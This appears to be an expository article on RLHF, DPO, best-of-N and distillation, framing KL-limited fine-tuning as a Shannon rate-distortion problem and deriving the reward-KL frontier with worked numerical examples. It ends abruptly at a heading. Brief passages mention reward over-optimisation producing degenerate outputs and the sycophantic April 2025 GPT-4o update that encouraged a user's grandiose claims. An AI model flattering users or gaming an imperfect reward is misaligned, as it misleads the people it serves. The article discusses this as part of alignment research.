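# Reward versus divergence in fine-tuning, treated as a rate-distortion problem

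## What does fine-tuning trade off, and what is rate-distortion theory?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict what comes next from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Fine-tuning raises some measure of quality, called the reward, but it also moves the model away from where it started. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon began in 1948 and made precise in 1959, deals with a different trade-off, between the fewest bits that can describe a signal and the amount of error the receiver will tolerate. The two trade-offs have nearly the same mathematics.

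### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Researchers write this distribution as π(y|x) and call it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here the prompt is the situation and the entire response is one action. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before the fine-tuning being studied.

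A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x. Sometimes a program can compute it by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Otherwise, developers train a reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a neural network learns scores that predict their choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' rewards. People then prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

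If only the average score mattered, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Developers do not want this, partly because a reward model is an imperfect measure of what people care about. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong as results of too much optimisation.

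The other worry is forgetting. Before fine-tuning, a model already has many abilities that the reward does not measure, and training can damage them. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of performance on old tasks closely tracked the distance between the old policy and the new one (R² = 0.96). This is rather surprising because they measured that distance only on prompts from the new task.

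So developers charge for movement. The standard objective is

expected reward − λ · KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL is a measure of how far the policy has moved and the KL penalty λ is the price, in reward, of one unit of it. One can also set a cap, a KL budget Δ, and look for the highest expected reward under the cap. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems in 2026 still restrain the policy through its KL divergence from a reference.

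### KL divergence by hand

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence for a given prompt is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability after fine-tuning and its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

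Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. Fine-tuning raises A to 3/4. Then

KL = ¾ log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

If the policy always answers A, its divergence from the reference is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Returns diminish even in this small example. If A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, raising the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.131 nats of divergence, and raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds another 0.562.

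The order of the two policies in the formula matters. Swapping them changes the answer from 0.131 to 0.144. (Shenfeld and colleagues used the swapped order when they measured forgetting.) The difference is small here but can be very large when a response is rare under the reference policy. In the original order, KL divergence penalizes adding a new response much more than dropping an existing one. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.001 and fine-tuning raises it to 0.5, the KL divergence is 2.76 nats, whereas removing A entirely would give about 0.001 nats. If the reference gives a response zero probability, any policy that sometimes writes it has infinite KL divergence.

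A real model has too many possible responses to sum the formula over all of them, so developers sample responses from the new policy, compute the log-probability of each under both policies, and average the difference. Log-probabilities add along a response, so KL divergence tends to grow with length. For example, an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Per-token and per-response figures can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds. From here on, KL divergence means KL(π‖π_ref), in nats and over whole responses, unless stated otherwise.

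Total variation, a second measure of difference, is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions. In the first example it is 0.25, because A went from 50% to 75%. In the example with the rare response it is 0.499, only about twice as large, although the KL divergence is about twenty times as large. Total variation is the useful measure for questions about particular kinds of behaviour. If the total variation between two policies is at most 0.02, the probability of any type of response, such as flattery, differs by at most two percentage points between them.

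### Four families of methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reference policy, a set of prompts and a reward model to produce new model weights. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares the scores with a second network's predictions, and stops pushing a token's probability once the latest round of updates has changed it by more than a set ratio. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit but drops the second network, and instead compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. Because the limit applies to each round separately, the policy can still move far from the reference over many rounds, and the KL penalty restrains this total change.

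Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a reference policy and a fixed set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It also produces new weights, but needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) explains that the loss compares how far the probabilities of the two responses have shifted relative to the reference, and that training widens the gap between these shifts in favour of the preferred response.

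For each prompt, best-of-N draws N responses from a reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward under a reward model. This procedure has its own distribution over responses without changing the weights, so it is a policy and has a KL divergence from the reference policy.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate one or more teacher models. In the simplest version, the student trains on text that a teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and training uses the teacher's probabilities to correct the student. Lambert describes a recent recipe in which developers train specialists for separate skills, largely by reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

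### Shannon's rate-distortion function

Rate-distortion theory begins with a source, which is a random process that emits symbols, such as repeated tosses of a fair coin. If there isn't enough room to store every result exactly, the stored version yields only a reproduction, which may contain errors. A distortion function d(x, x̂) measures the error in reproducing the symbol x as x̂. For coin tosses the natural choice is Hamming distortion, which is 0 if the reproduction is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average distortion D is then the fraction of tosses reproduced incorrectly.

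The cost on the other side of the trade is information. The mutual information between source and reproduction is

I(X;X̂) = Σ p(x,x̂) log [p(x̂|x) / p(x̂)],

and it measures how much the reproduction reveals about the source. It is zero when the two are independent. The formula is also an average of KL divergences: for each source symbol x, take the divergence of the reproduction's distribution given x from its overall distribution, then average over x. Tutunov and colleagues recall a useful fact about this average. Replace the overall distribution with any other fixed distribution and the result can only stay the same or grow, so mutual information is the smallest average KL divergence to a common starting point.

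Shannon's rate-distortion function is the least mutual information compatible with a given average distortion:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all p(x̂|x) with average distortion at most D.

For the fair coin the answer has a closed form:

R(D) = log 2 − h(D), for D between 0 and ½,

where h(D) = −D log D − (1−D) log(1−D) is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of an event with probability D.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* give a short proof. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the toss before seeing the reproduction, which is log 2, minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. Anyone who knows the reproduction and whether it is wrong knows the toss, so the remaining uncertainty is at most the uncertainty about whether an error occurred. With an error rate of at most D, that is at most h(D). Every scheme therefore has mutual information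 of at least log 2 − h(D). A scheme attains this bound exactly if its errors occur with probability D regardless of the reproduction.

At D = 0 the function equals log 2, or one bit per toss, which is what perfect storage requires. At D = ½ it is zero, because guessing achieves that error rate without storing anything. At D = ¼ it is 0.131 nats, or 0.189 bits, the same value as in the example with responses A and B. When the coin lands heads, the best reproduction is heads with probability ¾ and tails with probability ¼, while over all tosses it is heads half the time. The values match because the KL divergence between those two distributions is the same sum as in the earlier example.

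As defined so far, R(D) solves a minimisation problem about a single toss. Shannon's coding theorem connects it to actual storage. A code maps a block of n tosses to one of M possible codewords, and later turns the codeword back into n symbols. Its rate is (log M)/n per toss. The theorem guarantees that for any rate above R(D), some codes with long enough blocks have average distortion at most D, and that no code with a rate below R(D) does. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of compressing 100 tosses into 50 bits. Storing half of the tosses and guessing the rest gets 25% wrong. But R(0.11) is half a bit, so in theory the achievable error rate at that compression is about 11%.

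The guarantee concerns long blocks, and codes for short blocks can do much worse. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) works through blocks of two tosses, with one bit to describe each block. There are four equally likely sequences and only two possible reproductions, so at least two sequences are reproduced with at least one toss wrong, and the average error rate cannot be below 25%. Storing the first toss and ignoring the second achieves that rate. This code uses half a bit per toss, while Shannon's limit for the same error rate is 0.189. The excess shrinks as blocks get longer, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for a biased coin, where n is the number of tosses per block.

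### Three questions about one curve

All four families of methods produce a policy, and every policy has an expected reward and a KL divergence from the reference. A method at a given setting can therefore be plotted as a point, with KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) note in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that researchers commonly compare methods by plotting such points as curves. The reward-KL frontier is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each KL budget, so it forms the upper boundary of the possible points. Engineers can use Shannon's function to measure how much a given code wastes. Can one frontier be used to measure how far every fine-tuning method falls short, even though DPO doesn't use a reward model and a distilled student may have been trained only on its teachers' outputs?

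If a method lands close to the frontier, is its policy also close to the optimal one, which is a reweighted version of the reference policy? Reward and KL divergence are only two numbers, while describing a distribution over responses takes enormously many, so two policies might earn nearly the same reward at the same KL divergence but produce quite different responses.

Whether methods near the frontier all approximate the same optimal policy matters most for failures, because methods that do might also fail in the same ways. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied with encouragement. If the methods all approximate the same policy, a developer who finds such a fault after training with PPO might gain little by switching to best-of-N with the same reward and reference policy.

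## In what sense is KL-limited fine-tuning a rate-distortion problem?

Shannon's problem is to minimise the mutual information I(X;Y) over all rules p(y|x) whose average distortion is at most D. A developer who wants a certain expected reward has to minimise the average of KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) over prompts, among all policies that reach that reward. To turn one problem into the other, read the prompt as the source symbol and the response as its reproduction, and define the distortion as

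d(x,y) = r_max(x) − r(x,y),

where r_max(x) is the highest reward available for the prompt x. This is negative reward, shifted so that it never falls below zero. The shift depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

The solutions have the same form too. At a price of λ per nat, they are

Shannon: p(y|x) = q(y) exp(−d(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Fine-tuning: π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

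where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The fine-tuning solution is the tilted policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. What differs is the distribution in front of the exponential. In fine-tuning it is the reference model, which the developer takes as given. In Shannon's problem it is the overall distribution of reproductions, which is part of the solution.

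The literature uses "distortion" in three ways. Here it has Shannon's meaning, with lost reward as the distortion. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes best-of-N as raising reward "at a distortion cost", but there the distortion is the KL divergence, which corresponds to Shannon's rate. In social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable utility to the utility that a voting rule delivers, and some theoretical work on RLHF has adopted that meaning.

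### When the match is exact

Suppose for a moment that the reference policy ignores the prompt, so that it is a single distribution q(y). Let m(y) be the overall distribution of responses under the new policy, averaged over prompts. For any prompt and response,

log [π(y|x)/q(y)] = log [π(y|x)/m(y)] + log [m(y)/q(y)].

Now average both sides over prompts and over responses from π. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from q. On the right, the first term becomes I(X;Y). The other term depends only on y, and responses overall follow m, so its average is KL(m‖q). Hence

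average KL(π(·|x)‖q) = I(X;Y) + KL(m‖q).

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, the right answer is A for one and B for the other, and a policy is right three times in four on each. The mutual information between prompt and answer is 0.131 nats, as for the coin. If q gives A and B a probability of ½ each, the average KL is also 0.131 nats. If q gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the average KL is 0.354 nats, and the extra 0.223 nats comes from starting with a lopsided q.

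A developer who could choose q as well as π would set q = m, which would make the extra term zero and leave exactly Shannon's problem. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) applies this choice of q to decision-makers in general, with a "world-state" in place of the prompt and an action in place of the response.

The standard way to compute the solution is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between two updates:

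1. Hold q fixed and set π(y|x) proportional to q(y) exp(r(x,y)/λ).
2. Hold π fixed and set q to the overall distribution of responses under π.

The first update gives the best policy for the current q, and the second removes the KL(m‖q) term, so neither can make the objective worse. In the example with two prompts, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and λ is 0.91. If q(A) starts at 0.8, successive rounds lower it to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, approaching ½. Genewein and colleagues note that the procedure converges to the unique maximum if the initial q gives some probability to every response that the solution needs. They also note that it takes a lot of computation, because each round uses the reward of every response to every prompt. Computing all these rewards is infeasible for a language model.

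### Where it loosens

A real reference policy depends on the prompt, so it answers questions much better than any single distribution q(y). It also stays fixed during fine-tuning. Either property is enough to make KL differ from mutual information.

The KL divergence from a reference model and the mutual information between prompts and responses do not bound each other. For example, a reference model might correctly answer two equally likely questions, about the capital of France and the capital of Japan. Before fine-tuning, its KL divergence from itself is zero, but the mutual information between its prompts and responses is log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the model is then trained to give the same refusal to every prompt, the mutual information falls to zero. If the reference gave that refusal with a probability of 0.001, the KL divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats.

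Penalizing I(X;Y) has a different effect from penalizing KL(π‖π_ref). Genewein and colleagues describe a shop's recommender system that sees what a customer has just bought. The ideal suggestion for that item (a sleeve for a laptop, say) is worth 3 units of utility, the best-seller in its category 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader category 1.6. As the penalty on information increases, the optimal policy increasingly groups purchases together and recommends items that are fairly good for many of them, which is sensible for a shop with limited processing power. A chatbot trained with a strong penalty on I(X;Y) would likewise drift towards giving the same answer to every question, whereas a strong penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) would return it to the reference model, whose answers still depend on the question.

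With a fixed reference that depends on the prompt, the penalised problem also splits into a separate problem for each prompt, connected only by the shared coefficient λ. In a real network the problems also share weights, which neither formula takes into account. Because the reference is fixed, Blahut-Arimoto has no q to update and ends after its first step, which gives the tilted policy.

The training loop in Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* makes each newly tuned policy the reference for the next round. This differs from the update in the Blahut–Arimoto loop because the new reference still depends on the prompt. After k exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(k·r(x,y)/λ), so without a stopping rule it moves toward the highest reward rather than Shannon's optimum.

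### KL as a limit on what a response reveals

An information-theoretic reading does survive if the source is the reward function instead of the prompt. Suppose a developer draws a reward function R at random, fine-tunes a policy π_R for it, and samples one response Y to a fixed prompt x. The reference policy existed before the draw and doesn't depend on R. For this prompt, then, π_ref(·|x) is just the kind of fixed distribution that the derivation requires, and

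average over R of KL(π_R(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) ≥ I(R;Y).

The two sides are equal if the fine-tuned policies average to the reference policy. *Decision, Inference, and Information* finds the same relation in active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as one process of inference. In that theory, the KL divergence from an agent's prior habits is an upper bound on the information rate, and the bound becomes tight once the agent learns its habits from its own behaviour.

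To illustrate the inequality, suppose R is one of 1,000 equally likely grading rubrics and the average KL divergence is 2 nats. Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can pick the right option from limited information, then implies that an observer who sees one response can name the rubric at most 39% of the time. This bound applies on average over the rewards a developer might have chosen. If everyone already knows the reward, the response provides no further information about it, however large the KL divergence.

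### KL as the cost of a search

Researchers treated behaviour as a channel with limited capacity long before language models. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*, Shannon's original paper on rate-distortion theory mentioned a connection with control, and Sims later introduced the idea to economics as "rational inattention". The version closest to fine-tuning comes from work on bounded rationality, the study of decisions made with limited time, memory or computing power. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) proposed an agent that starts with a default policy and is penalised for KL divergence from it. This is the RLHF objective, with the default policy as the reference policy. Their 2012 paper, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the same trade-off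 by analogy with free energy in physics.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use a model of search to explain why the cost should be KL. An agent draws options at random from its default policy until one lands in a target set. If the set has probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. They require a cost that depends continuously on p alone, rises as p falls, and adds up over successive stages, so that narrowing the options to one in a hundred has the same cost as narrowing them to one in ten twice. Only a multiple of −log p meets these conditions, so the cost is proportional to the log of the expected number of draws.

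Suppose the reference policy puts probability p on a target set of responses, and the new policy is the reference restricted to that set. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is then exactly −log p, and exp(KL) = 1/p is exactly the expected number of draws from the reference needed to get a response in the set. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, sampling until an answer is correct produces this policy, with the correct answers as the target set. The divergence depends only on p, not on the number of possible responses.

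This argument depends heavily on the additivity condition. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from a weaker requirement, that cost must rise whenever a decision-maker shifts probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Many cost functions satisfy this requirement, including KL. So the search model makes KL a natural cost function but doesn't show that it is the only reasonable one.

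For policies that are not simple restrictions of the reference, exp(KL) can badly underestimate the number of reference draws needed. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability of the rare response A from 0.001 to 0.5, with a KL divergence of 2.76 nats, so exp(KL) is about 16. But 16 draws from the reference contain A less than 2% of the time, and no method of selecting among them can return A more often than that. It takes 693 draws to have an even chance of seeing A.

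Flamich and Wells (2024) explain in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* that an exact method that decides only among the samples it has already examined needs, on average, at least as many samples as the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is 500 in this example. For approximate imitation, they guarantee that about 2^((KL+1.5)/δ) samples, with KL in bits, are enough to bring the total variation from the target below δ. This guarantee can be very loose. For A and δ = 0.1, it gives about 2^55 samples, though 511 are enough. exp(KL) is best read as an order of magnitude for well-behaved cases and as a lower bound in general. Genewein and colleagues prove the lower bound for rejection sampling, which draws from the reference and accepts each sample with a probability that depends on its reward.

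KL is a much better measure of description length. In channel simulation, a sender knows the target distribution while a receiver has only the reference, and the two share a source of randomness, which can be the same long list of reference samples. The sender picks a sample so that the choice follows the target distribution, then transmits its position in the list. In the example with A, about half the messages point to an ordinary response near the top of the list and take almost no bits. The other half point to the first A, which is typically several hundred places down the list, but sending its position takes only about 10 bits. The average is about 5 bits, not far above the KL divergence of 4.0 bits.

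Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, review the general result. When the shared samples come from the overall distribution of outputs, the minimum rate R\* satisfies

I(X;Y) ≤ R\* < I(X;Y) + log(I(X;Y) + 1) + 2.74 bits.

The logarithmic gap is unavoidable when mutual information is the measure, because some channels are near the top of this range and others near the bottom. Flamich and colleagues define a related quantity, functional information, that determines the minimum rate to within 1.45 bits. They also use it to derive a lower limit for lossy compression, and the best variable-length code for a block of any length exceeds that limit by less than 2.45 bits in total. This is a considerable improvement for short blocks, since Shannon's theorem needed long ones.

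All of this applies literally to methods that search when the model is used, such as best-of-N. A fine-tuned model produces its response in one draw. The search happened during training, and the KL divergence does not measure how much computation it took.

### A mutual-information version of DPO

Tutunov and colleagues apply the argument to language models, using a prompt-free prior ζ(y) in the role of q. They show that optimising ζ turns the KL penalty into a penalty on I(X;Y). They then hold ζ fixed and follow the usual DPO derivation, solving the tilted optimum for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, which leaves the DPO loss with ζ in place of π_ref.

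Different choices of ζ give eight existing methods. Setting ζ to π_ref gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to the previous round's policy gives DICE, an iterative variant. Setting it to π_ref divided by a factor that grows exponentially with answer length gives R-DPO, which was designed to stop DPO from producing overlong answers.

The framework is useful as a catalogue but weaker as evidence that DPO is a rate-distortion method. All eight priors depend on the prompt, but the step from KL to mutual information requires a prior that does not, so the objective that yields DPO no longer contains mutual information. Several of the priors also contain the policy being trained, although the derivation of the tilted optimum treats ζ as fixed. The prior for SimPO, a variant without a reference model, even depends on which response people preferred. Because the prior can be chosen so freely, it is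 not surprising that many losses fit the framework.

Tutunov and colleagues also prove that optimising ζ together with the policy gives a loss no higher than with any fixed ζ. This is true of any extra free variable in a minimisation, and a lower loss need not mean better answers. They report no experiments.

### Human feedback as the narrow channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, also applies information theory to alignment but puts the limit before training starts. In this model, what people want passes through their judgment and then through the signals they give, such as ratings. Each stage can carry only so much information. If a person wants one of M equally likely things and any wrong guess costs 1, Fano's inequality gives

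expected loss ≥ 1 − (C + log 2) / log M,

where C is the capacity of the feedback channel in nats. With 1,000 possibilities and a capacity of 2 nats, the loss is at least 0.61, whatever the learning algorithm. Cao concludes that more labels cannot get past this floor while the capacity and the number of possibilities stay the same.

The conclusion depends on C covering everything the feedback conveys about the target. If people could give many independent signals about the same target, the information would add up and the floor would drop. Cao also suggests that once a model has extracted all the useful signal, more optimisation fits the quirks of the channel, and that sycophancy may be an example. This interpretation is consistent with reports of sycophancy, but the inequality does not imply it.

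A KL budget limits how far the policy may move in response to a reward. This is separate from the quality of the feedback, which can be poor even when the KL budget is unlimited. Even a perfect reward doesn't help much if the policy is hardly allowed to move.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

This mathematics does not show that a policy with a small KL divergence forgets less. A policy can have a small divergence on one set of prompts and still change a lot on others, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

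Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from elsewhere. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO retained more of their old abilities.

The R² of 0.96 between KL and forgetting that Lambert quotes comes from a much smaller test than the language-model experiments, where R² was 0.71. In the small test, a three-layer network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and forgetting meant getting worse at classifying pictures of clothes. KL(π_ref‖π) was the best predictor, with an R² of 0.96. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), reached 0.93, total variation 0.80, and measures of weight change between 0.34 and 0.58.

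The most convincing evidence is an intervention in the digit task, where any even digit counts as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies score 100%. Shenfeld and colleagues found the one closest in KL to the original network and used it to supply labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the distribution a network learns seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

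*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved models less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL(π_ref‖π) and forgetting was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit), and a larger KL divergence did not always go with more forgetting. The KL estimates came from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise. Still, KL divergence alone could not have predicted a model's losses on old tasks with much precision. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism and that the relationship remains untested in frontier models.

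## How much reward can a given KL budget buy?

A KL budget sets an exact limit on the expected reward a policy can achieve, regardless of how well KL predicts forgetting. For now, we consider a single prompt and omit it from the notation. The height of the reward-KL frontier at a budget of Δ is V(Δ), the largest expected reward E_π[r] of any policy π with KL(π‖π_ref) at most Δ.

### From a budget to a price

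A problem with a cap often becomes easier if a price replaces the cap. The result is the Lagrangian

E_π[r] − λ (KL(π‖π_ref) − Δ).

Since λΔ is a constant, maximising this over π is the same as maximising the penalised objective. Yang and colleagues solve it by folding the reward into the logarithm. The reward r equals λ log exp(r/λ), so

E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref) = −λ Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ))].

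The denominator is nearly the tilted policy π_λ, except that its terms add up to Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) instead of one. Dividing it by Z and taking log Z out of the sum gives, for every policy π,

E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum and its score is λ log Z. *Playing the network backward* (2026) proves the same identity for λ = 1 and shows that if the reference is uniform, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus, which is standard in reinforcement learning.

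When λ is set so that KL(π_λ‖π_ref) equals the cap Δ, the identity implies that any policy within the budget has an expected reward of at most λ log Z + λΔ, which π_λ attains. So V(Δ) is the expected reward of the tilted policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* through strong duality, a general theorem on when the capped and penalised versions of a convex problem have the same answer. The limit applies to every method, including those that never use the penalised objective.

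The formula for π_λ reweights whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, so the formula does not give a developer a usable model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) converts the formula into token probabilities for a case where each token depends only on the one before it and each adjacent pair of tokens has its own reward. The optimal probability of moving from token a to token b is then the reference probability times exp(r_ab/λ), times a factor for the reward available from continuations after b. A backward recursion from the last token computes these factors. In a real language model, the next token depends on all the preceding text, so there are far too many factors to compute.

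### The curve for three responses

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has an example small enough to solve by hand. The reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The best response is the rarest, and the average reward before fine-tuning is 0.086.

At λ = 0.336, the factors exp(r/λ) are 1.05, 1.63 and 11.48. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.787, 0.326 and 0.574, which add up to Z = 1.686. Dividing by Z gives the tilted policy: 0.466, 0.193 and 0.340. Its expected reward is 0.318 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.425 nats. Other values of λ give the rest of the curve.

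| λ | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.750, 0.200, 0.050 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.686, 0.212, 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.591, 0.212, 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.141 |
| 0.336 | 0.466, 0.193, 0.340 | 0.318 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 | 0.190, 0.106, 0.704 | 0.598 | 1.535 |
| 0.1 | 0.005, 0.006, 0.990 | 0.812 | 2.910 |
| → 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.820 | 2.996 |

As λ falls, the middle response first gains probability and then loses it. Lowering λ makes a response more likely as long as its reward is above the policy's current average. The middle response's reward, 0.164, is above that average at λ = 1 but below it at λ = 0.5.

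### Why the curve bends, and where it ends

Dropping the last term of the identity leaves an inequality that holds for every policy and every λ:

E_π[r] ≤ λ log Z + λ KL(π‖π_ref).

On the plot of reward against KL, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ. Every policy lies on or below it, and the tilted policy lies on it. For λ = 0.336 the line is 0.176 + 0.336 × KL, so no policy with a divergence of 0.6 nats can have an expected reward above 0.377. (The frontier there is 0.373.)

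The frontier is the lowest of all these lines at each KL, so it is concave, and its slope at any point is the λ of the line that touches it there. λ is therefore the rate at which extra KL yields extra reward. At 0.425 nats, a developer can get about 0.0034 more reward for another 0.01 nats, and at 2.910 nats only about 0.001. Concavity also follows from the option of tossing a coin to choose between two policies. This gives the average of their rewards at a KL no higher than the average of their KLs, so the frontier can't dip below a straight line between two of its own points.

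If the rewards differ at all, the slope is infinite at zero KL, so the first small movement away from the reference gains a lot of reward relative to the KL it uses. The curve ends where the policy puts all its probability on the best response, and a larger budget can't increase the reward further. The KL divergence there is −log π_ref(best response), which in the example is −log 0.05, or 2.996 nats. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the curve ends at the reference policy restricted to those responses, and the KL is minus the log of their total probability under the reference.

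For a language model, this endpoint can be at a very large KL divergence. If the best response to a prompt has 500 tokens, and the reference policy gives them an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token, the curve ends at 250 nats.

### The same curve in large-deviation theory

Write s = 1/λ and

ψ(s) = log E_ref[exp(s·r)],

where E_ref is an average over responses from the reference policy. This is log Z seen as a function of s, and statisticians call it the log moment generating function of the reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) sets out its derivatives. The first, ψ′(s), is the expected reward of the tilted policy, and the second, ψ″(s), is the variance of the reward under that policy. A variance can't be negative, so the tilted policy's reward never falls as λ decreases. Its KL is sψ′(s) − ψ(s), which changes at the rate sψ″(s). Dividing the reward's rate of change by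 the KL's gives 1/s, which is λ, the slope found above.

The Legendre transform of ψ is

ψ\*(m) = max over s of [s·m − ψ(s)].

*Information Projection and Large Deviation* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2016) proves that, for m between the reference mean and the maximum, ψ\*(m) is the smallest KL divergence of any distribution whose mean reward is at least m. V(Δ), the most reward achievable with a KL budget of Δ, is therefore the inverse of ψ\*.

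Probability theorists use ψ\* to measure how unlikely an unusual average is. The chance that n responses drawn from the reference policy have an average reward of at least m shrinks roughly like exp(−nψ\*(m)). In the three-response example, the chance that 20 draws average 0.318 or more is at most exp(−20 × 0.425), or about 1 in 5,000. Reaching a given average reward therefore takes more KL when the reference policy is less likely to reach it by chance.

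The text of the responses therefore affects the frontier only through their rewards. Two prompts with the same distribution of rewards under the reference policy have the same frontier, even if one is a request for a poem and the other for a tax calculation.

### The gain as a two-way KL divergence

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression for the reward gained at the optimum. Taking logarithms in the formula for the tilted policy and solving for the reward gives

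r(y) = λ log [π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ log Z.

Average this over responses from the tilted policy, and then over responses from the reference:

E_λ[r] = λ KL(π_λ‖π_ref) + λ log Z

E_ref[r] = −λ KL(π_ref‖π_λ) + λ log Z.

Subtracting one from the other removes log Z:

E_λ[r] − E_ref[r] = λ [KL(π_λ‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_λ)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. In the example, the two divergences at λ = 0.336 are 0.425 and 0.267 nats. Multiplying their sum by λ gives 0.232, which is the difference between 0.318 and 0.086.

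λ KL(π_λ‖π_ref) is the penalty in the objective, and λ KL(π_ref‖π_λ) is the net improvement in the objective. In the example, the penalty offsets about 0.14 of the 0.23 gain in reward, leaving a net improvement of about 0.09.

The result holds for any reward distribution for which these quantities are finite, whereas the earlier bound on the gain, proportional to the square root of KL, needed an assumption about the tails. But it holds only for the tilted policy, which a training run may not produce. Using it to compute V(Δ) requires knowing the reward distribution as well as the budget, because λ and the second divergence both depend on that distribution.

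The same algebra appears in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (2021), which studies a learning algorithm that picks a model's weights at random, with probability proportional to a prior times exp(−α × training loss). The algorithm's expected overfitting is a symmetrised information measure divided by α, and dividing by α corresponds to multiplying by λ here.

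### Estimating the frontier before training

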